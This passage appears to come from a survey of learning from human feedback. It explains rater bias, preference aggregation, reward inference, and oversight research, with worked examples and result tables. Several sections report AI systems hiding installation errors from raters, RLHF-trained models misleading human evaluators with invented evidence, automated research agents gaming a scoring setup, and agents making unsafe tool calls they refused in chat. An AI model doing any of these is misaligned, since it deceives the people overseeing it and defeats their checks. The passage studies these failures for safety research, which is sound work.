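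The extra answers do harm when raters share a bias. If 60% of raters make the same mistake on the distinguishing case, 55 answers lower the odds of the correct concept from 1:9 to about 1:780. Voting has the same problem. The majority of 101 independent raters is right about 98% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Chatbot Arena's voters may share a bias, since they favoured agreement with users' invalid moral claims. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites another example from experiments by Wu and Aji, in which people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. To discover a shared bias, a developer needs an independent check, such as questions with verified answers. Measuring agreement won't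 reveal it, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

### A small gain for most, a large loss for the rest

When people really do want different things, the difficulty is deciding what to do with their answers. Suppose answer A contains a joke that 51% of people mildly enjoy, gaining 1 unit each. The other 49% find it deeply upsetting and lose 10. Answer B leaves out the joke and is worth 0 to everyone. The average value of A is

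$$0.51 \times 1 + 0.49 \times (-10) = -4.39.$$

But if everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins 51% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons gives A a lead of $\log(0.51/0.49)$, or 0.04 points, and a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer will always tell the joke.

Each comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. If the 49% lost only 0.1 each, they would make the same choices, but A's average value would be positive, at 0.46. No algorithm could distinguish these two situations using such comparisons alone, however many it had.

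Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one case, and others include the rater's mood and the instructions the rater received. The *Borda count* of an answer $a$ is the average probability that it beats the alternatives:

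$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts, if there is unlimited data and the pairs are drawn uniformly at random. With only two answers, this is just a majority vote.

With three or more answers, the reward model's ranking can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats C every time and gets 40% against A, so its average is 70%. The reward model ranks answers by this average, so it puts B first. Without C, which no one prefers to B, it would have put A first. The answer the system learns to give can therefore depend on which answers the developer collected comparisons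 on.

The Borda count replaces each person's liking for an answer with that answer's rank among all the answers, then averages the ranks. A loss of 10 and a loss of 0.1 count the same if they put the answer in the same place in the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions assistant. Most of its users are well off and would prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. That slightly improves the answers for the majority but could greatly harm the poorer students.

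The average value isn't always the better standard, because maximising it can let a small group with very intense preferences decide for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues say this could be quite dangerous. They also prove that ordinary preference learning does rank answers by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The joke example doesn't meet that condition because opinions vary about A but not about B.

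*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's caution that results from voting theory may not carry over exactly to language models. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an immense number of answers, and the model changes while developers collect the data.

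### Rewards that include the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ becomes

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

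where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another, the "categorical" version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution indicates that something outside the model's input affects how people judge the answer. Unlike uncertainty due to a shortage of data, this spread remains however many comparisons there are.

They tested the idea on hh-rlhf, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. A reward model trained on both halves receives no information about which instruction the rater was following, so the instruction is hidden context. They then tested the reward model on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one, and they recorded how often the reward model scored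 the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often it scored the more helpful answer higher on harmless prompts.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

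The improvement came from the pessimistic score, which is based on the bottom 1% of each answer's predicted distribution. An answer about how to cut down a stop sign, for example, is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, so its distribution is wide and its pessimistic score is low. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since the average score did worse than the ordinary model. The version with a normal curve improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and its helpfulness accuracy fell by two points.

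The predicted distributions also showed that the data mixed two standards. The answers could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use this percentage to detect context that nobody had recorded.

These results only cover how reward models score existing answers. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the pessimistic score, and optimisation might produce harmful answers whose spread the reward model underestimates. Pessimism is also a crude way to settle disagreements. It would correctly reject the joke, but if 49% of people gained 10 from an answer and 51% lost 1, a pessimistic score could also reject it, even though its average value would be +4.39. The Pell Grant information is close to that case.

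Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to disagreements between individual raters. They found that ordinary reward models score two answers almost as far apart when people disagree as when they agree. In one such model, trained on majority verdicts, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better answer, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called it a tie. Their alternative learns from every rater's verdict and predicts a distribution. It was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

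A system that can detect a contested case doesn't have to pick a side. For example, it could ask the user who wanted advice about a necklace how much detail they want. However, Zhang and colleagues found that evaluations in which a language model judges the answers tend to penalise models for asking such questions, so developers who optimise for those evaluations would train models not to ask them.

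### Choices that do not reveal what people want

To correct for a shared bias, a developer has to know which part of a judgement is the bias. A rater who picks a flattering answer may want accuracy but be susceptible to flattery, or may want flattery and be good at choosing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can settle which is true.

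They describe a person's behaviour in every possible situation as a policy $\pi$. A *planner* $p$ stands for all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases, and turns what the person wants, a reward $R$, into behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The trouble is that for any reward whatever, some planner turns it into the behaviour observed. All of these fit the flattered rater:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
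|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sensibly, except that flattery sways her |
| Nothing | She would behave the same whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |

This is a deeper problem than telling whether the goal is the coin or the wall. Moving the coin distinguishes those two goals, but the four accounts of the rater predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing behaviour can't distinguish them.

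Preferring the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three absurd accounts are little longer than a description of the behaviour. The sensible one is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias operates. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include such details. Even if the sensible account were fairly simple, reversing both the reward and the planner would give an equally good explanation of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

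The first part of the argument is a nearly trivial proof. The claim that the sensible account is more complex is only a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments. The paper concludes that a system needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Collecting raters' reasons doesn't avoid the problem, since giving a reason is also behaviour. But the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say would rule out the absurd accounts.

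Later researchers accepted the result and studied how much one has to assume. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person plans fairly well or that the system already has the true reward for some tasks. Learning the biases gave better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned so imprecisely that it lost more accuracy than it gained by learning the biases, and an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better.

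In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. If the system had the correct model of the irrationality, seven of the eight kinds could improve its inferences about the reward. For example, a far-sighted driver might merge the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted one starts to overtake only if she does. When the system treated a biased person as merely noisy, the usual assumption, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

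Raters' errors can be informative, as the joke shows. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they make more mistakes when less is at stake. Those who gain 1 from the joke then choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. Raters choose A in 37% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. This depends on errors becoming rarer as the stakes rise, which wouldn't be true of a rater who is just tired.

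*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small mistake in a model of human error can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses a contrived case, and in the experiments the error in the reward fell consistently as the human model improved. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning values with no assumptions, but roughly correct assumptions may therefore be good enough in practice. The evidence for this comes mostly from small simulated worlds, where the researchers could check the inferred reward against the true one.

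### Confidence, pooling and discussion

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another of its research agendas, raises the open question of whether developers could get better training signals by weighting raters' answers by confidence, pooling several raters' answers, or letting raters talk before they decide. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. That assumption fits cases of random error and shared bias, but it doesn't fit the joke.

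**Weighting** raters' verdicts makes sense if their accuracy is known. By Bayes' rule, an independent rater who is right with probability $q$ should get a weight of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so one who is right 90% of the time counts as much as five or six who are right 60% of the time. Stated confidence can substitute for $q$, and the repeat test suggests that it is somewhat informative, since people were less consistent when their preference was slight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* accordingly used only the "much better" verdicts to test models. But discarding slight preferences could also discard distinguishing cases, which may be the ones raters find hard. And if a shared bias makes people confident, weighting by confidence strengthens the bias.

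Confidence ratings could also help with real disagreement, because they give some idea of how much people care. If 51% said "slightly better" and 49% said "much worse", a developer could see that the joke was a bad idea. But people use such scales differently and might exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that even with plain comparisons, raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

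Pooling raters' judgments helps most when their errors are independent. Discussion makes errors less independent, but it can correct a factual mistake that most of the group would have made if one member notices it and points it out. AISI cites Navajas and colleagues (2018), who found that discussion had a disproportionately large effect on a group's accuracy. Kirk and colleagues note that groups who deliberate may reach different conclusions from people who give feedback individually, as PRISM's participants did.

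### Whose concept should the system learn?

If people want different things, there may be no single human concept for a system to learn. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise the common aim of making assistants helpful, harmless and honest on these grounds. They quote the Anthropic researchers who collected the hh-rlhf dataset: "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater could apply their own meaning consistently, so repeat tests would not detect the difference. What helps one person may also harm another, and a rater who sees a single conversation can't easily judge harms that arise across society.

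In the talk *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, Kirk adds that a person's choices can conflict with their stated preferences. A user might say that an assistant shouldn't pretend to be human, yet choose one that does. Even a system personalised to one user would then need a rule for whether to follow what the user says or what they choose.

The criticism is strongest for contested values. CoinRun has a single intended concept, and PRISM's participants largely agreed that facts matter. Clearer instructions resolve some disagreements, and a system can handle many others, such as those about length and format, by adapting to each user. This adaptation works less well when the answer affects other people or animals. For example, MultiPref's raters disagreed about whether a model should explain acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

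For questions like that, the developer has to choose whose judgements count, and the choice affects how well the model serves different people. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked one model for everybody. Small panels were more likely to pick a model that people rated poorly. Panels of 100 men served the US sample less well than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants served the US sample as a whole better than representative panels did, but served the people in it who weren't white worse.

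## Raters who cannot see or check everything

Even the most representative panel can judge only what it sees. Someone who rates a summary without reading the original, or a program without testing it, is rating how good the work looks. Good work usually looks good, so "looks good to the rater" is a proxy for "is good". When a bad answer looks good, the rater approves it, and that approval fits the proxy but contradicts the intended concept. Such feedback therefore favors the proxy, whereas the feedback in the coin example fit both the coin and the wall. As with any bias that raters share, more feedback on these cases reinforces the proxy instead of correcting it.

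### An agent that hides its errors

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does when raters observe only part of what happened, whereas in the robot-feeding experiment the reward model lacked information. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the run with the higher expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the preference as if it were based on what really happened.

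In their main example, an AI assistant installs software by typing commands, and the rater sees only the log. After installing a graphics driver, the assistant can skip a second package (CUDA), install it normally, or install it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed to install it and hid the error. Let $p$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden error.

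Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure is worth $-4$, or $-6$ if the error is hidden and nobody knows to fix it. Installation succeeds half the time, and the log reports every success. If the log is silent, either the installation was skipped or it failed and the error was hidden. A rater who gives the hidden failure a probability of $p$ will therefore value a silent log at $-6p$.

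| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a trusting rater ($p = 0.2$) | Value to a suspicious rater ($p = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Installs it normally | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Training on the trusting rater's feedback produces an assistant that hides errors. The assistant would install CUDA normally only if the rater believed that a silent log meant a hidden error more than two thirds of the time. In simulations with different rewards, Lang and colleagues found that agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

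Suspicion doesn't always help, though. In a second example, the assistant has to install NumPy, a package for the programming language Python. Normal installation prints a message only if it fails. A "verbose" option also reports success, but in a long log the rater would rather not read. Suppose the rewards are as before, except that the long log reduces the value of a success by 2. Now let $p$ be the probability that the rater takes silence to mean success.

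| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a suspicious rater ($p = 0.1$) | Value to a trusting rater ($p = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Installs it normally | 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs it with a long log | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The suspicious rater gets unwanted logs, while the trusting rater gives credit to an assistant that does nothing. With these numbers, no level of trust makes normal installation look best, because skipping it always produces a silent log and installing sometimes produces an error.

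### Why one of two failures has to occur

Lang and colleagues define the two failures by comparing a run's true total reward $G$ with the total $G_{\text{obs}}$ that the rater would estimate from the observations. The rater's overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to raters than the truly best policy does and they overestimate it more on average. The assistant that hides errors is an example. A policy shows *overjustification* if it does worse than the best policy but raters underestimate it less on average, as with the assistant that prints long logs to impress a suspicious rater.

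In an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, compares the two behaviours to those of a child who has to clean the house. The child can sweep dirt under the couch, or take a detour through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him carrying a broom. Emmons explains that "deceptive" here doesn't imply that an agent intends to deceive or models the rater's mind. An agent can find the behaviour by trial and error.

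The paper's main theorem is that if the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures. By definition, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$. The policy that looks best has a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$ than the optimal policy and a lower average $G$, so its average $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation ($E^+$), less underestimation ($E^-$), or both.

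The theorem assumes that a given situation always produces the same observation and that comparison data is unlimited. It doesn't quantify the resulting harm. It also doesn't apply to a rater who knows exactly which policy produced the run and reasons perfectly about its consequences, since that rater's estimates would be correct on average. Real raters are unlikely to come close to that knowledge or reasoning.

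Hiding an error is more worrying than producing a long log that wastes people's time, because it removes the information someone would need to fix the problem. Filan suggests that someone worried about an AI system doing things wrong might welcome some overjustification, because it keeps people informed.

### When training makes errors harder to find

Raters can also miss errors that are in full view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers, so they could measure how often people were wrong.

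In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need much longer than three minutes to read it. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

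The researchers compared the same models before and after RLHF on 250 problems per task. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
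| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so the higher approval came almost entirely from raters accepting more mistakes. In the first row, raters did worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't reflect a change in which problems the model failed.

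Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers trained models on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

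Before RLHF, the reading model often argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters had to rely on tests, and incorrect programs often passed all the tests the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. A program with that pass rate would pass three randomly chosen tests about 2% of the time, so this one evidently failed mainly on cases that raters didn't think to try.

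The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback than the reading result, because the training reward didn't use human judgements. The researchers had noticed that raters usually tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The reward is a reasonable substitute for human judgement, but it may exaggerate how precisely a model can learn raters' habits from a reward model.

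Giving raters more time while collecting the training data may not be enough. The people who judged arguments for the training data had no time limit, yet training on their judgements produced the largest rise in the raters' error rate. However, the people who were misled after the training had only three minutes, and they might have caught more mistakes with more time.

Both models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but they could be harder to find, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on o1, a stronger model from 2024, which found that o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. This finding is relevant to whether stronger models mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often raters fail to notice.

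Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the models' internal activity. In earlier work, a similar detector had scored 99.3% (where 50% is guessing) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their detector did little better than chance on the models that had become misleading through RLHF. Success at detecting deliberately planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can find errors that arise by accident.

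### Modelling what raters believe

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could interpret the feedback correctly. The maze experiment with unnoticed notches applied the same idea, using software that inferred both a walker's goal and her mistaken beliefs about the maze.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the software-installation examples. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four. A reward model that had the rater's exact beliefs produced the right policy in three, but they attribute one of the three to luck because the feedback didn't determine the right reward even when the beliefs were known.

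The CUDA example shows why this can happen. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. Raters' choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function could assign a very high value to success with hidden errors and a very low one to ordinary success, and still fit every choice. Training on it would teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than training that ignores the rater's limited view.

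In the NumPy example, by contrast, the feedback determines the value of every run, up to a constant that makes no difference. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

It is unrealistic to specify a probability for every possible sequence of events, as these examples do. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs in terms of a limited number of features. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is present in a run $\xi$, let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly the rater believes each to be present after observing $o$, and let $R$ list how much the rater values each. Then

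$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad G_O(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot R,$$

where $G$ is the true value of the run and $G_O$ is the value in the rater's feedback. A developer who knows $\epsilon$ can use the feedback to work out $R$, and then apply $R$ to what really happened.

In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary RLHF rewards the robot for putting its hand there. If the developer knows that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer can treat the same approval as evidence that grasping is good.

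If every video of a hand held in front of the ball looks like a grasp, the rater never evaluates holding the hand there without grasping, so the value of doing that remains unknown. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all the observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. Here, a second camera angle could supply the missing case.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so the paper also shows when a broader model can replace the exact one. The broader model must be able to express every set of values and feedback that the true model could. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, which might be rich enough to include the human ones. This is only a proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. It would also face a difficulty seen in the image experiments, where a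 strong model's measure of similarity differed from people's until researchers adjusted it.

### Raters who expect too much of the agent

Raters may also have to guess what an agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who sees a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff may prefer the short road. But if training produces a car that can't copy the manoeuvre precisely, following that preference could send it over the edge.

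Their model of preferences makes this guess explicit. It keeps the usual Bradley-Terry formula but scores each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as the rater imagines. Suppose a risky route leads to a junction where one turn earns 10 points and the other loses 10, while a safe route earns 0. A rater who imagines a perfect agent values the risky route at 10. If the trained agent takes the wrong turn 60% of the time, the risky route is worth −2 on average.

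Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters' expectations should match what the agent can do after training. They prove that if a rater's estimate for one action is wrong by $\delta$ points, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ points, where $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent could lose up to ten points from a one-point error. The proof assumes that raters answer without noise and that the agent learns to follow every preference.

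In simulations, beliefs close to this ideal usually gave the best results, and assuming a perfect agent often did worse. In a study with people, simple information about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences, so developers can influence these beliefs. But it is hard to know what to tell raters, because the agent's final abilities depend partly on the feedback they are about to give. Underestimating the agent is also a problem, since a competent car would needlessly take the long road.

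This repair also can't reveal an error that the agent has already hidden. But it might make raters more suspicious of a log that shows no failures, if they knew that such agents tend to hide them.

### Help from other models

AI systems could help raters see more. Wen and colleagues list several methods researchers have tried: splitting a task into smaller ones, generating test cases, writing critiques, and having models debate each other. They point out that most studies haven't tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

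Test generation looks promising for the programming task, where raters tried only a few simple cases. But if developers trained a model to pass the generated tests, it might learn to fail only on cases those tests don't cover, as the original model had learned to fail only on cases the raters didn't try.

Raters could also inspect a few runs completely and the rest with less effort. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mix of the two, and also letting raters question the agent about what it did. Truthful answers would tell the rater about the discarded error messages. But checking whether the answers are truthful brings back the original problem, unless developers can read the answers from the model's internal state, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

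### Learning past the supervisor's mistakes

All of these repairs try to improve the feedback or its interpretation. A more optimistic idea is that a capable model might learn what its supervisor meant and ignore the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

They first trained the small model on correct labels, then used its imperfect predictions as labels for a much larger model. As a comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which shows the best it could do. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

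$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model gets 60% right, the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, and the strong model could have reached 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model.

The strong models, which belonged to the GPT-4 family, almost always did better than their supervisors. How much better depended on the task.

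| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, up to about 40% for closer pairs | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting ChatGPT raters' preferences | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

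The confidence method rewards the strong model for being sure of its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language benchmarks, it raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference in size between the weak and strong models was largest. The last row is the most relevant to RLHF because it involves training a reward model. In that case, the extra training raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, which still left most of the gap unrecovered.

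Part of the success may be due to what the strong model had already learned. Many of the language tasks probably resembled text in its original training data, so the weak labels only had to indicate which skill to use. If a future model has abilities that people never demonstrated in writing, they may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

### Mistakes that a model can copy

A strong model's ability to ignore its supervisor's mistakes depends on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. If a supervisor labels 80% of answers correctly and the other 20% are random mistakes, a strong model with enough data can still learn the correct rule, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) could reach 1.

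Now suppose the supervisor accepts every false answer that quotes a statistic, and that these answers make up the 20%. A strong model can learn this pattern too, and more data only makes it easier to learn. If the model does learn it, it has learned "looks good to the supervisor", so it will reproduce the supervisor's verdicts exactly and its PGR will be 0.

Burns and colleagues found signs of such copying. The strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have reproduced some of the mistakes. When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

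Larger models copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. Initial experiments with artificial errors also suggested that strong models generalise better when the errors are harder to imitate, although the confidence method could help even with errors that are easy to imitate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports some of these findings mathematically. It traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the strong model too long on weak labels.

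A large model may copy human errors more easily than it copies a small model's errors. Large language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they are likely to be good at predicting what people will think, including when people are wrong. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main reasons their results could be too optimistic.

They also measured only how well models labelled existing answers, and didn't train a system to score well on those labels. A reward model that had learned to avoid most of its supervisor's mistakes could still fail if reinforcement learning led a system to exploit the rest.

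### An automated search for better methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, later had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to learn from weak labels. The agents worked with two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and a dataset of preferences between chat answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

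A form of AI assistance, in which the strong model learned to write critiques that helped the weak model judge, was one of the four methods the researchers tuned, so it recovered at most 23% of the gap on this dataset. This is discouraging, but the supervisor was a tiny language model, and a person might make better use of a critique.

Several of the agents' methods estimate when the weak labels are likely to be wrong. One, with a PGR of 0.78, predicts the supervisor's error rate from signals such as its confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it, then uses Bayes' rule to correct the labels. This resembles the proposals to model a rater's beliefs, except that the software learns the supervisor's weaknesses from data. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model already groups them.

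Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well two of the methods transferred to other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in programming, apparently because it relied on the strong model's initial judgements, which were poorer for code.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that reached 97%. The researchers suspect that their way of getting judgements from the model was too simple.

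The 97% also depended on scores based on the correct labels. The agents couldn't see the labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They sometimes tried to game this scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the attempts it detected. The experiment is meant to represent a situation where people can't judge a system's work, and there they couldn't supply such scores. The agents would have to develop a method on tasks that people can check, and it might not transfer to tasks that they can't.

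In a later experiment from the same research programme, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, look for ways to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. So a weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 could again use benchmarks to check which attempts had worked, and those benchmarks cover only failures that people already know how to recognise.

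## Chat-based feedback and agents that use tools

Most of the feedback on language models described so far concerns text. An *agent* built on a language model also calls *tools*, programs that let it send email, edit files or make payments, and it may take many steps before a person looks at the result. Developers hope that a model that has learned to behave well in conversation will also do so as an agent. But in conversation, "never write anything harmful" and "never do anything harmful" lead to the same responses, because writing is all the model can do. If a model learned only the first rule, it might commit fraud as an agent even though it would refuse to explain how to do so.

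### Refusals that disappear when tools are available

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in five open models. They wrote 384 sets of harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. For each set, they gave a model the same request as a plain chat question and again with tools available. Programmed rules then flagged forbidden tool calls, such as those that requested protected health data or left out a required approval.

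| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure is misleading, because it seems to come from rarely using tools rather than from using them safely. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The change of wording may also have affected the comparison, since the versions with tools mentioned specific tools by name. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

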